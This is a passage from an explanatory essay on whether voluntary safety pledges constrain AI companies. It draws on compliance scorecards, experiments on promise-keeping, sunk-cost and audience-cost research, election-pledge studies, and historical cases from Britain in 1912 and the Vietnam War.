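| Red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) | 35% | Only two companies covered every risk on the list |
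| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% | Eight companies got nothing |
| Securing model weights (the files that make up a trained model) | 17% or 23% | Most companies got nothing |

The paper's two average scores for weight security differ because it scores Palantir inconsistently. The text lists Palantir among eleven companies with no points, which gives the 17% average in the abstract. The detailed table gives Palantir full marks, which raises the average to 23%.

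These scores are weaker evidence of broken promises than they seem, because the low average mainly reflects what companies disclose. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, was a promise to publish anything, but companies that disclosed nothing about the other seven were still marked as failing them. For weight security, companies have a good reason not to describe their defences, because doing so would help a thief.

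High scores are also hard to interpret. Eight companies satisfied the commitment on marking audio and images because they had no such content to mark. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which companies do anyway to sell their products. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even when a company's other conduct worked against the commitment, because the commitments did not define how much action was enough.

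No one scored the companies before they signed, so the scores don't measure how much the commitments changed their behavior. A company that rose from 6 indicators to 12 after signing would score 40%, while one that had met 24 all along would score 80%, even though the commitments had changed only the first company.

The Seoul commitments allow a fairer test, because their signatories promised to publish a policy by a deadline. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, checked all sixteen companies against the deadline of 10 February 2025 and graded them. Ten, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. Six received an F, and the best grade was a B-, for Anthropic. The thresholds for unacceptable risk were vague at every company, including those that had published on time. The grades depend partly on what the Midas Project thinks a good policy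 should contain, but a company that published nothing broke its promise regardless of how policies are graded.

Some companies would have published safety policies without the Seoul promise. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by a nonprofit that tests AI models, dates the first such policies to September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit. It counts twelve companies with a policy by late 2025. Twenty had signed the promise by then, so at least eight signatories had no policy. Meta and Google, however, released theirs within days of the deadline. The summit in France was a good occasion for publicity in any case, but the most natural explanation is that the promise affected when they published. They still wrote the contents themselves, including the qualifications about what was commercially practicable and what other companies did.

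The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, examined how companies changed their pledges over time. It gathered public documents up to 3 June 2026 and surveyed the nine companies, five of which responded. Seven outside experts then graded the companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Each expert graded the areas he or she knew and chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged the grades.

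The panel concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached danger thresholds. Anthropic had replaced its promise to pause with a promise to consider pausing, depending on its competitors. OpenAI's updated framework allowed it to adjust its requirements in response to competitors. One reviewer thought that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. The institute also noted that all four companies had once banned military uses of their models and had reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026.

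Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports two objections to the index. One is that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of its panellists share its concerns. The other is Mistral's complaint that the grading penalises companies that publish their models' weights, because their customers choose the safety controls. The institute itself says it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. These are good reasons to be careful with the grades, but they matter less for the finding on pause pledges, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a published policy.

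The retreat is the best AI evidence for the cheap-talk view, since the companies loosened their promises as their models grew more capable and the promises became more likely to hold them back. It doesn't show that any of them reached a threshold and released a model anyway. It also creates a difficulty for the simplest form of the view. If breaking a pledge had no consequences, the companies could have ignored their policies instead of rewriting them. They chose to rewrite them and take the criticism, so they must have expected an open breach to be worse, perhaps partly because of the penalties in California's SB 53. This fits better with the idea that a pledge has some force and that companies get out of it in the way that hurts them least.

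### What makes a pledge bind

If companies look for the easiest way out of a pledge, making it bind means closing the easy ways out. People who believe that a pledge's form determines whether it binds expect it to constrain its maker when it is specific, observable, owed to a party that relied on it, and hard to abandon.

A specific pledge names an action, and preferably a date or a test, so that two people with the same facts would agree on whether the company kept it. The two researchers who scored the White House commitments disagreed about a quarter of the time, which suggests those commitments fell short of this standard. A breach is observable if somebody outside the company can see it. A party relies on a pledge when it spends money or gives something up because of it, as the ministry in the earlier example did when it retrained its staff. If the company breaks the pledge, that party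 has a measurable loss and a reason to complain, while members of the public usually have neither. Leaving is costly if the company can't avoid a loss by giving notice or editing the text.

These features multiply one another. Let L be the company's loss if somebody successfully challenges a breach. Let n be the probability that anyone notices the breach, s the probability that the wording is clear enough to prove it, and c the probability that somebody then acts. The expected cost of breaking a promise to hold back is

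H = n × s × c × L.

If L is 600, n and c are 0.5 and s is 0.4, then H is 60, as in the worked example, and the company releases if the risk is below 4%. Vaguer wording that cuts s to 0.1 reduces H to 15 and raises the threshold to 8.5%. Doubling the loss to 1,200 while the wording stays vague lowers the threshold only to 7%, so heavier penalties do little when a breach is hard to prove.

The pledges in this field differ a good deal on these points:

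| Pledge | Specific | Outsiders can see a breach | Somebody relied on it | Costly to leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 White House commitments | Mostly not | Seldom | Nobody in particular | No |
| A company's own safety framework | In part | They can read the text but not most of the tests | Nobody in particular | Not much, while the company can revise it |
| Promise in the White House Accord to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 | Yes | Yes, if the company names the auditor | Nobody in particular | Bad publicity |
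| OpenAI's memorandum with California | Mostly | The attorney general can see some breaches | Arguably the state | Yes, OpenAI needs the state's consent |
| A supply contract with a delivery date | Yes | The customer can | The customer | Yes, if it provides for compensation |

If a pledge's form determined whether companies kept it, they would keep contracts more often than voluntary statements. A company that wanted to escape a contract would negotiate with the other party, whereas it would let a voluntary statement lapse or quietly reword it. Within a single pledge, companies would do the part that outsiders can check and neglect the rest. The Seoul commitments fit this pattern fairly well, because several companies produced a document around the required date and filled it with conditions.

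Promises to deliver should usually bind more firmly than promises to hold back, because they tend to come with a customer, a date and a price, and a missed date is easy to see. When a company breaks a promise to test a model properly, outsiders may find out only from an accident or an employee, because the released model looks like any other product. In 2024 a whistleblower told the Washington Post that OpenAI had planned the launch party for GPT-4o before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. According to Transformer, the newspaper reported that the company had rushed its internal tests into one week. If the whistleblower was right, OpenAI put a publicly visible launch date ahead of its White House commitment to test models before release.

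On this view, however, a promise's force depends on its form, not on whether it favors or delays deployment. A contract that forbids delivery until a named laboratory has completed named tests should bind as strongly as one that sets a delivery date, and a chief executive's remark that a product is coming soon should hardly bind at all.

An agreement on elections provides some evidence that companies respond more to people with power over them. In February 2024, 27 technology companies promised to act against deceptive AI-generated election content. The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) examined three occasions when they could report progress. When Mark Warner, who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to them, 85% supplied some information. Fewer than half sent a report for the agreement's own website, and 12 of the 27 answered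 the Brennan Center, a policy institute. Warner had the most power over the companies, but he also wrote first, which may explain some of the difference. Answering a letter is also much easier than keeping a promise. Even the replies to Warner covered only 75% of the commitments on average, and the Brennan Center did not verify the companies' answers.

The view that a pledge's form decides whether it is kept has two problems. Companies choose which specific pledges to sign and will avoid those they expect to break, so a good record on contracts may mean only that companies are careful about what they put in them. The view also becomes circular if its supporters decide afterwards which pledges would have been damaging to break, since they could then put every kept pledge in that group. A fair test would rate the form of each pledge before anybody knew the outcome.

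The third difficulty is that a precise pledge can specify the wrong thing. A company that commits to a particular test may later discover that the test misses the real danger or fails harmless models. Stelling and colleagues accept that discretion may be pragmatic while the science is uncertain. Their benchmark comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to learn what to specify. Anthropic had the highest score of the twelve companies, at 34%, and the median was 18%. But a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so scientific uncertainty doesn't explain all the vagueness.

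### Where the three views disagree

**Does a promise change a company's decision or only reveal it?** Some people think a promise itself pushes its maker to follow through, because it starts the spending and attaches somebody's name to the plan. On the cheap-talk view, a promise reveals at most what the company already intended. If a pledge's effect depends on its form, both can be true, because a costly pledge alters the decision and also attracts companies that will find it easy to keep. Separating these effects would require assigning promises at random, which is possible with laboratory volunteers but hardly with AI companies.

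These views differ on whether a condition attached to a pledge keeps its force. Suppose a developer promises a ministry a model by October, provided that it passes its safety tests. If escalation is the main danger, the condition will lose force as the date approaches, because the ministry has made plans and the minister remembers the date better than the condition. An executive who invokes the condition will seem to be backing down. Someone who regards pledges as cheap talk expects the developer to invoke the condition when that is convenient and reinterpret it otherwise. If a pledge's form determines whether it binds, the outcome depends on whether the condition names the tests and who judges the results.

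**Are promises to deliver harder to break than promises to hold back?** All three views can explain a record in which companies launch on time and relax their safety promises. Escalation explains it by the money and reputation that people have invested in the launch. On the cheap-talk view, companies want to sell their products, so promises to deliver look strong and promises to hold back look weak even if neither has any effect. If the difference comes from the form of the promises, it should disappear when both kinds are equally specific and breaking them has equally serious consequences. Cases can separate the views when delivery has become unattractive to the company itself, or when a promise to hold back has the force of a contract.

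When a company breaks a pledge, customers can penalize it through contracts, governments through law, and employees by leaving or speaking out. Scorecards are meant to add reputational pressure, which the Future of Life Institute states is part of its reason for publishing its index. Its chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the index was already affecting discussions inside companies, citing as evidence that more than half of them had answered the survey. But xAI, which had answered the previous survey, did not answer this one and received an F. The pressure may be strongest on companies that already care about their reputation for safety.

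A larger penalty for breaking a promise improves release decisions only if the promise moves the company toward the risk threshold that is best for society. In the earlier example, a company that bears half of an accident's cost of 1,000 releases its model at any risk below 20%. If the release is worth 100 to society as well as to the company, the best threshold for society is 10%. A penalty of 50 for breaking a promise to hold back would lower the company's threshold to 10%, or (100 − 50) / 500. A penalty of 150 for breaking a promise to deliver would raise it to 50%. With a penalty of 100 for breaking the promise to hold back, the company would never release without the auditor's approval, even if the model were perfectly safe.

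## Experiments and records on whether promising changes later choices

When a company keeps a pledge, the pledge may have caused its later choice or only signaled what it already meant to do. Economists have tried to separate these two possibilities by having volunteers make promises to strangers with small sums of money at stake. Political scientists have asked voters to judge presidents who break their word.

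### Promises between strangers

Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, used a two-player trust game. Player A can end the game at once, which gives each player $5, or leave the outcome to player B. B can take $14 and leave A with nothing, or choose "Roll", which gives B $10 and gives A a five-in-six chance of $12. In some sessions B could first write A a message, and many B players promised to choose Roll, though their promises weren't binding. In those sessions 67% of B players chose Roll, compared with 44% in sessions without messages.

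Charness and Dufwenberg attribute this to guilt. On their account, people dislike disappointing others, and a promise raises what A expects. B knows this, and so feels worse about taking the $14. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports a repeat of the experiment under a double-blind procedure, designed to remove outside influences such as B's wish to look decent in front of the researchers. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the original ones.

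Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, pointed out that a promise both raises the other person's expectations and puts the speaker under an obligation. A person might keep a promise for either reason, and the original game could not show which. Vanberg separated the two in an experiment with 192 students in Jena, who each played eight rounds, always with new partners.

In each round, pairs of students exchanged short messages before they knew which of them would be the decider. The computer then picked one, who chose between taking 14 euros and leaving the partner nothing, or taking 10 euros and letting a die roll determine the partner's payment. Just before this choice, the computer gave half of the deciders a new partner from another pair. These deciders knew about the switch and could read the messages their new partner had received. The partners did not know whether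 a switch had happened, so those who had received a promise expected just as much from a stranger as from the person who had made it.

If people keep promises only to avoid disappointing others, deciders would treat a stranger who has received a promise as well as they treat their own partner. If people care about keeping their own word, they would treat their own partner better than the stranger. The table gives the share of deciders who chose Roll.

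| | Still with own partner | New partner, who had received someone else's promise | New partner, who had received no promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider had promised to Roll | 73% | 54% | 52% |
| Decider had not promised | 52% | 54% | 56% |

Deciders who had made a promise were much more generous to the person they had promised than to a stranger hoping for the same thing, although they thought both expected about the same from them (0.80 and 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1). The difference in generosity was in the same direction in all six sessions. Chatting alone does not explain it, because deciders who had promised nothing were no more generous to their own partners than to new ones.

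The same figures allow a rough estimate of how much promises changed choices and how much they only signalled generosity. Among deciders who kept their partners, those who had promised chose Roll 21 points more often than those who had not. Of that gap, 19 points (73 minus 54) disappeared when the decider no longer faced the person who had received the promise. The other 2 points (54 minus 52) are what one would expect if people who make promises are slightly more generous anyway. Almost all of the gap in this experiment therefore came from the promise itself.

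The middle column of the table matters most for companies. A safety committee deciding on a launch that the chief executive has promised is in a similar position to a decider with a new partner, because it knows that the customer received a promise from someone else. In Vanberg's experiment, promises made by someone else raised the decider's estimate of what the partner expected but had no measurable effect on the choice. However, a committee acts for the same company as the person who promised, which may give it a sense of obligation that Vanberg's students had no reason to feel.

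The students in Vanberg's experiment had also talked back and forth and often made each other the same promise, which is closer to an agreement than to an announcement. When researchers in Rome repeated the partner switch with 226 students and a single one-way message, they got the opposite result. Students who had made a promise chose Roll 74% of the time with the person they had promised, 70% of the time with a new partner who had received another student's promise, and 59% of the time with a new partner who had received no promise. People in this setting honoured inherited promises almost as often as their own, which supports Charness and Dufwenberg's explanation.

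A published safety policy is a one-way promise, while a contract signed after months of negotiation is more like an agreement. If the laboratory results carry over, the policy constrains the company mainly through other people's expectations, so its force should fade if the company lowers those expectations in advance, for example by announcing that the policy is under review. Someone who personally negotiated the contract should feel bound by it even if the customer no longer expects much.

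### Who chooses to promise

In the Rome experiment, 74% of the students who had sent a promise chose Roll with their own partner, compared with 29% of those who had not, a gap of 45 points. But students who had promised still chose Roll 59% of the time with a stranger to whom nobody had promised anything. About 30 of the 45 points therefore seem to reflect the kind of person who makes promises.

Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters (2015) concluded that promises had not made people in their experiment more trustworthy, and that cooperative people were simply more likely to make them. In the design they described in *Promises as Commitments* (2012), player B wrote a message that had a 50% chance of never reaching player A. B players who had promised were more trustworthy than the others even when A had received only a blank sheet, which suggested that people want to be consistent with their own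 words, whoever hears them. *Why do promises affect trustworthiness, or do they?* (2015) added a group that could write messages but could not make promises, and cooperation in this group was no lower.

*The Sources of the Communication Gap* (He, Offerman and van de Ven, 2015) suggests that both conversation itself and the chance to make promises increase cooperation. Pairs of students in Amsterdam played a prisoner's dilemma once, for money. Each earned 8 euros if both cooperated and 4 if neither did. If only one cooperated, the defector earned 12 and the cooperator earned nothing. When the students chose before meeting, 21% cooperated. Meeting in silence for ten seconds first made little difference. Talking for two minutes raised the rate to 43% when the rules forbade promises and to 77% when they allowed them.

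The last two groups differed only in their promises, and the gap between them is 34 points. He and colleagues nevertheless attribute only about 15 points, 26% of the total rise in cooperation from 21% to 77%, to people feeling bound by their own word. Most of the rest comes from people recognising whether the other person is likely to cooperate. Many people cooperate only if they expect the other person to, and a promise reassures them.

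A promise can thus change what others do even when it does not change what its maker does. This could matter for promises to hold back, since several AI companies have written safety policies that depend on what their competitors do. If one company's pledge to wait for an audit persuades a competitor to wait too, the pledge has delayed the competitor's release, even if the company that made it does not wait. The effect depends on the competitor believing the pledge. In Amsterdam most people kept their promises, so believing them was reasonable.

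### Promises that somebody asked for

Governments usually ask for the pledges that AI companies make to them, and often write the text. Ismayilov and Potters (2017), in *Elicited vs. voluntary promises*, tested whether it matters that a promise was requested. They used Charness and Dufwenberg's game, but let player A write to player B first in 84 pairs. A asked for a promise or for cooperation in 73% of these pairs, and 95% of the B players who received such a request made a promise. The A players trusted these promises more than voluntary ones.

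The B players did not earn the extra trust. Those who promised on request were no more likely to choose Roll than those who promised unprompted. Overall, 44% of B players chose Roll when A could write first, against 50% in 31 pairs where only B could write, a difference too small to be meaningful in samples of this size. Ismayilov and Potters still think asking is worthwhile, because people who don't promise unprompted are very unlikely to be trustworthy. However, a government that asks every company for the same pledge cannot learn which companies would have volunteered one.

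Whether people word a promise themselves may matter as well. Charness and Dufwenberg (2008), in *Broken Promises*, replaced free messages with a ready-made promise that B could send or not send. Participants then behaved much as they did when B could send nothing. Signing a statement that somebody else drafted, such as the White House Accord, resembles sending the ready-made message more than writing a free one. The comparison is limited because the Accord was signed in public rather than sent anonymously, and its signatories may have negotiated its text.

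All these promises cost little to keep. Vanberg's deciders gave up 4 euros by keeping theirs, and he paid them for only one of their eight rounds, whereas a company that delays a model may give up vastly more revenue. Time seems to be less of a problem. In *Trust and Promises over Time*, Ederer and Schneider found that communication, mostly in the form of promises, raised cooperation by about 50% even when three weeks passed before the promised act. But nothing happened in those three weeks to make the promise look like a mistake. None of the experiments on promising include a bad test result, so evidence on how people respond to one has to come from the research on sunk costs.

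### How far the sunk-cost findings hold

Arkes and Blumer's theatregoers and airline presidents persisted partly because they had already spent money. Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014), in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, combined 98 results from between 1976 and 2013 and found clear evidence of this sunk-cost effect. They also separated two kinds of decision that earlier researchers had often mixed together. In a utilisation decision, a person decides whether to use something they have already paid for, such as a theatre ticket. In a progress decision, a person must spend more to get any benefit at all, as with a half-built aeroplane.

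A company halfway through training an AI model faces a progress decision. Once the model exists, launching it is closer to a utilisation decision, like whether to use a ticket already bought, although further testing and safeguards still cost money. Roth and colleagues found that past spending influences utilisation decisions less as time passes after the payment. This gives a company a reason to pause between finishing a model and deciding whether to launch it, apart from anything it learns from tests in the meantime.

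The studies in their review disagree a good deal. One researcher found that people's willingness to put more into a project rose steadily with the share of the budget already spent. Friedman and colleagues (2007) ran a computer treasure hunt in which sailing to an island used up part of a limited budget, but most players ignored what they had spent on the voyage when deciding whether to keep digging or leave. In a large field experiment in Zambia, households that had paid more for a water purifier did not use it more.

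The results may differ because the treasure hunters faced the same kind of choice repeatedly, while Arkes and Blumer's students answered a single imaginary question. Executives at a frontier laboratory fall somewhere in between. They launch several models a year, which gives them practice, but they seldom learn what would have happened if they had cancelled one.

Most of the volunteers were students, and Roth and colleagues found that the effect is stronger among students and young people than among older adults, so it may be smaller in a boardroom. Training in economics did not reliably reduce the effect. In one study, bank employees with such training still let what they had paid for a holiday influence which trip they took. Other researchers found no effect among people familiar with the type of decision.

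Sunk cost is also only one of several reasons people stick with a failing plan. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) combined 35 years of research on escalation of commitment to compare the explanations for it, and Roth and colleagues cite it for this view. That view fits Staw's finding that people persist more with failures they chose themselves.

*Banking on Commitment* (McNamara, Moon and Bromiley, 2002) also found evidence of escalation in a real organisation, a bank making commercial loans. Monitoring lending officers more closely reduced escalation, as did giving the loan to a different officer. The second result supports giving a launch decision to someone who did not make the promise. But because a worse risk rating would trigger the bank's intervention, some officers refused to downgrade their borrowers and kept lending to them.

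AI companies' safety policies could create the same incentive. OpenAI's promise to stop development at "critical" capability gives anyone committed to launching a model a reason to rate it just below that level. An outside reviewer would have to check the rating itself, because a review that begins only after the company declares the threshold crossed would come too late to correct this.

Escalation can also last far longer than a product cycle. Sleesman describes a later review he wrote with three colleagues, which covers failing start-ups, government programmes and an English hospital that kept up unsafe practices for more than a decade. He highlights positivity, the tendency to look on the bright side, as a factor in all these settings. It is hard to tell from such cases how often organisations stop in time, because projects cancelled early leave researchers little to study.

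### Whether audiences punish broken promises

Fearon's theory of audience costs depends on the public punishing leaders who back down. Michael Tomz's *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007) tested this in a survey experiment with about 1,100 American adults. They all read about a country that invaded its neighbour and a US president who sent no troops. In one version, the president had said at the outset that the United States would stay out. In the other, he had threatened to drive out the invaders.

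In Tomz's experiment, disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher for a president who had made a threat and backed down than for one who had made no threat, although both ultimately responded to the invasion in the same way. Disapproval rose further if the president had escalated before backing down. Those who disapproved mostly objected to the damage to the country's credibility. Because Tomz assigned the versions at random, the broken threat caused the extra disapproval. The experiment does not show whether presidents foresee that disapproval and act on it.

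Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked at crises since 1945 and found hardly any evidence of audience costs, the domestic penalties leaders face for backing down from public threats. Leaders seldom made threats that left them no way out, because they thought it unwise. Snyder and Borghard also argued that the public cares more about whether a policy is good than about whether it matches what the leader said earlier. Marc Trachtenberg (2012), in *Audience Costs: A Historical Analysis*, examined a dozen crises between great powers and found little evidence that audience costs were decisive in any of them.

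Defenders of audience cost theory reply that historical cases are poor evidence against it. Kenneth Schultz argued in *Looking for Audience Costs* (2001) that leaders who expect a heavy penalty for backing down avoid doing so, which means the retreats historians can observe are mostly those with a small penalty. This explains why so few leaders have suffered for backing down. It doesn't fully answer Snyder and Borghard, because a mechanism that requires clear threats can't explain much if leaders rarely make them. But leaders may avoid clear threats because they take the penalty seriously, and companies may write "will aim to" instead of "will" for the same reason.

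Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger (2016) pointed out in *Decomposing Audience Costs* that one of Tomz's two presidents both threatened a war and broke his word, while the other did neither, so some people may have disliked the threat itself. They designed an experiment to separate the penalty for inconsistency from the penalty for belligerence, and concluded that earlier experiments may have overestimated how much people care about inconsistency. Reactions also depended on the audience, so a leader whose supporters dislike the use of force faces different costs from one whose supporters favour it.

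A company's audience is similarly divided. Customers who have planned around a launch date will resent a delay, while people who worry about the model's risks may have objected to the company setting a date at all. How much breaking the promise hurts the company will depend on which group it needs more.

Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz (2012), in *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision*, found that presidents lost less approval when they said new information had led them to back down. A failed safety test is also new information. If customers respond as these voters did, a company that withholds a promised model should lose less approval by publishing the test results than by giving no explanation.

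Survey respondents, however, were judging an imaginary crisis and had nothing at stake. A ministry that has retrained its staff for a model loses money when the model doesn't arrive, whatever the reason, and may want compensation more than an explanation. A consumer who can switch to a rival product within a minute may not get angry. Tomz's 16-point result is therefore better evidence that people dislike broken promises in general than of how much a company would lose by breaking one.

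### Election promises

Political parties have a much longer record of real promises than AI companies do. Robert Thomson, Terry Royed, Elin Naurin and colleagues compared more than 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries in *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (2017). They counted a statement as a pledge only if someone could later check whether the promised action or result had happened. Coders classified each pledge as fully, partly or not fulfilled.

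Parties that entered government kept many more of their promises than people commonly expect of politicians. The share they at least partly fulfilled ranged from roughly half in some coalition governments to more than four-fifths in British single-party governments. Parties that governed alone kept the largest share, even without a majority in parliament. In a coalition, a party was more likely to keep a pledge if it held the post of prime minister or if one of its partners had made a similar promise.

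Like the compliance scorecards for AI companies, these rates don't show whether a promise caused the action. A party that wanted lower taxes might have cut them without promising to in the campaign. The difference between governing and opposition parties shows the effect of holding power, since both had made promises.

The definition of a pledge also excluded vague promises such as "we will stand up for families" and covered only checkable ones such as "we will cut income tax by two points." As with companies' contracts, high fulfilment among checkable pledges may mean only that parties are specific about things they expect to do.

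The effect of sharing power does carry over from coalition governments to AI companies, because a release decision often needs more than one person's agreement. OpenAI's safety committee can halt a launch that its executives want, much as a coalition partner can block a bill. Giving several independent people a veto should make promises to hold back easier to keep, since one refusal is enough, and promises to deliver harder to keep, since everyone must agree. This should be true even if none of those people feels bound by what the company said. But it works only if they can use the veto without losing their positions, and coalition partners are usually safer from that than company board members because they have their own voters.

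## Qualified promises between governments: 1912, 1954 and 1979

The volunteers in the experiments on promising had no condition to invoke, unlike a developer whose promise to a ministry depends on safety tests. Governments have long made conditional promises to one another, and historians can now read many of the papers that ministers and officials wrote when deciding whether to invoke the condition.

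In 1912 Britain and France put in writing that their joint war planning obliged neither of them to fight. In 1954 President Eisenhower offered aid to South Vietnam if its government reformed. In 1979 the NATO allies agreed to station new American missiles in Europe while offering to negotiate about them. In each case some historians think the promise influenced what later leaders did, while others think those leaders followed their interests and would have done the same without it.

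### Britain and France

British and French staff officers began planning in 1906 how their forces might fight Germany together. Most of the British cabinet learned of these talks only years later, and several ministers feared that the officers were committing the country to a war and wanted the limits in writing. On 22 November 1912 the foreign secretary, Edward Grey, wrote to the French ambassador, Paul Cambon, who replied in similar terms. The Lonsdale Battalion, a website about a First World War unit, reprints Grey's letter. Grey wrote that consultation between experts was not "an engagement that commits either Government to action", and that the positions of the two fleets did not rest on an agreement to fight together. The governments undertook only to consult at once if either had grave reason to expect an attack.

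Grey mentioned the fleets because they had just moved. Britain had brought battleships home from the Mediterranean to face the growing German navy, and France had moved its Brest squadron to Toulon to join the rest of its fleet. Each navy had its own reasons. But France now had little left to defend its northern and western coasts, and Britain needed the French fleet to help protect its shipping in the Mediterranean. In August 1912 Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the navy, warned Grey that France could compel Britain to intervene if it could point out that it had left its coasts undefended by arrangement with the British navy.

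Cambon made almost exactly this argument on 1 August 1914, as war began on the continent. He told the senior official at the Foreign Office that France had moved its ships at Britain's request, on the understanding that Britain would protect the exposed coasts. This contradicted Grey's 1912 letter, which stated that the fleets' positions were not based on any such agreement. But Cambon was relying on what France had done since the talks, and the ships could not return to Brest in time.

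*The Millstone*, a history whose final chapter Flamborough Manor has put online, describes a British cabinet so divided on Saturday 1 August that immediate intervention appeared to be ruled out. On Sunday the ministers reluctantly accepted Grey's position. That afternoon Grey gave Cambon a written assurance that if the German fleet came into the Channel or through the North Sea to attack French coasts or shipping, the British fleet would give France all the protection in its power. He read the assurance to Parliament the next day, and it appears in The Lonsdale Battalion's *Great Speeches of the War*.

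This assurance was also qualified, since it depended on Parliament's support and applied only if German ships acted. Dominion's *Sir Edward Grey's Historic Speech* (1914), a New Zealand newspaper report, quotes Grey as saying that the assurance was "not a declaration of war" and that the government had not promised to send an army abroad. Still, ministers had now promised some of the help that the 1912 letter left them free to refuse.

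Grey was careful about the letter when he spoke to the House of Commons on 3 August. He began by promising to make clear what obligations the government was under (Grey, 1914). According to Sempa's *Foreign Secretary's Speech to House of Commons, World War I* (2014), he said that Britain had made no binding commitments to any power and that nothing it had done earlier "restricts the freedom of the House". Grey then turned to the friendship with France. Labour Affairs' *Parliament And World War One* (2014) quotes him as asking how far it entailed an obligation and replying, "let every man look into his own heart". He told the House that he felt such an obligation himself but didn't want to urge it on anyone who did not. The legal condition still held, and Grey appealed to a sense of obligation that it did not cover.

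Historians who think interests decided the matter can quote the same speech. Grey said he would look at the question "without sentiment", from the point of view of British interests. If Britain said nothing, France might withdraw its fleet from the Mediterranean. Britain had not kept enough ships there to deal with a combination of other navies, and might have to send more when it could least spare them. Grey also told the House that Germany would leave the northern French coast alone if Britain stayed neutral, an offer he rejected as far too narrow. If he had been concerned only with what Britain owed France for moving its fleet, the German offer would have met most of that obligation.

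Percy Molteno, a member of Grey's own Liberal Party, disputed his account of British interests in the debate that followed, objecting that "no vital interest in this country has been attacked" (Hansard, 1914). Britain declared war on 4 August over the German invasion of Belgium, whose neutrality Britain had guaranteed in 1839. The Conservative opposition was urging support for France, and Liberal ministers who wanted to stay out of the war knew that if the cabinet collapsed, the decision might pass to people who wanted to fight.

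The 1912 letter and Grey's rejection of the German offer therefore favour the interest reading, while Cambon's complaint and the timing of the naval assurance favour the view that the French connection itself influenced Britain's decision. Grey gave the assurance a few hours before Germany delivered its ultimatum to Belgium, when the cabinet had not yet agreed to fight for anything.

The two readings also overlap, because the Mediterranean interest Grey described came partly from how the navies had divided the work. If the officers had never talked, France might have kept more ships in the north and Britain more in the south, and Grey would have had a weaker case on both honour and interest. Belgium and the fear of a German victory might well have brought Britain into the war anyway. The promise better explains why a divided cabinet took its first step on 2 August than why Britain was at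 war two days later.

### The United States and South Vietnam

A conference at Geneva divided Vietnam in the summer of 1954, with a communist government in the north and Ngo Dinh Diem heading the government in the south. That October, in *Letter to the President of the Council of Ministers of Viet-Nam*, Eisenhower (1954) told Diem that the American ambassador would discuss a programme of aid with him, provided that Diem's government gave "assurances as to the standards of performance" it could maintain. In return for the aid, Eisenhower expected "needed reforms". He wanted South Vietnam to become a state capable of resisting "attempted subversion or aggression through military means", but he offered no troops and named no amount of money.

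The list of public statements in *Pentagon Papers Part V A Vol IB*, part of the Defense Department's secret history of the war, describes the letter as making aid conditional on Diem's assurances. According to *U.S. President pledges support to South Vietnam*, a History channel article, Diem agreed to the reforms but never carried them out. The aid continued, and President Kennedy greatly increased it. The Miller Center's history *The Kennedy Commitment* dates the start of this increase to his National Security Action Memorandum 111 of November 1961. Kennedy's officials again asked Diem for reforms in return but settled for much less when he resisted, which showed him for a second time that the United States would give aid without getting what it had asked for.

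Lyndon Johnson inherited this policy after Kennedy's assassination in November 1963. On 2 June 1964 he read Eisenhower's entire letter aloud to reporters, including the sentences on performance and reform. By then soldiers had overthrown and killed Diem, its recipient. Johnson (1964), in *The President's News Conference*, introduced the letter under the heading "America keeps her word" and then described the American commitment as "just the same" as Eisenhower's, "a commitment to help these people help themselves". He did not say whether Saigon had met the standards in the letter.

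Ten months later, after he had begun bombing North Vietnam and landed marines in the south, Johnson explained the war in a speech at Johns Hopkins University on 7 April 1965. "We are there because we have a promise to keep," he said. Johnson (1965), in *Excerpts from Speech Given by President Johnson at Johns Hopkins University*, said that every president since 1954 had offered support to South Vietnam and that the United States had thus made "a national pledge" to help it defend its independence. He didn't mention a condition. He based the pledge on everything that three presidents had said and spent over eleven years, not just on Eisenhower's letter. In a later appeal to Congress, Johnson called the commitment "irrevocable", whatever the risk and the cost.

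Eisenhower objected to this use of his letter. *Military Pledge to Saigon Is Denied by Eisenhower* (Frankel, 1965) reported him as saying that his administration had been talking about foreign aid, not military programmes. He telephoned Johnson on 18 August, the day the report appeared. According to the transcript in Petrini's *An Exceptional Alliance*, Johnson read out his press secretary's reply, which said that Johnson had quoted Eisenhower as "a historical indication" of the commitment and was himself responsible for the present policy. That is a much weaker claim than "a promise to keep". Although Eisenhower denied that his promise required the war, he supported it, telling Johnson in the same call that, as he now saw it, nothing else could have been done.

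Johnson had grounds to use the 1954 condition. *The War Bells Have Rung* (Herring, 2015) describes repeated coups in Saigon and a final pair of generals whom a State Department official called the bottom of the barrel. Senator Richard Russell, an old friend of Johnson's, suggested using this instability as an excuse to leave, but Johnson did not seriously consider it.

#### What officials wrote in private

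Speeches are poor evidence of motive, because a president who wants a war for other reasons still has cause to call it a promise. The private papers of 1965 are better. On 24 March John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defense, drafted a plan for his superior, Robert McNamara. In the text posted as Hostos Community College's *Proposed Course of Action re* (1965), McNaughton gave weights to the American aims:

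| Aim | Weight |
|---|---|
| Avoid a humiliating defeat that would damage the American reputation as a guarantor | 70% |
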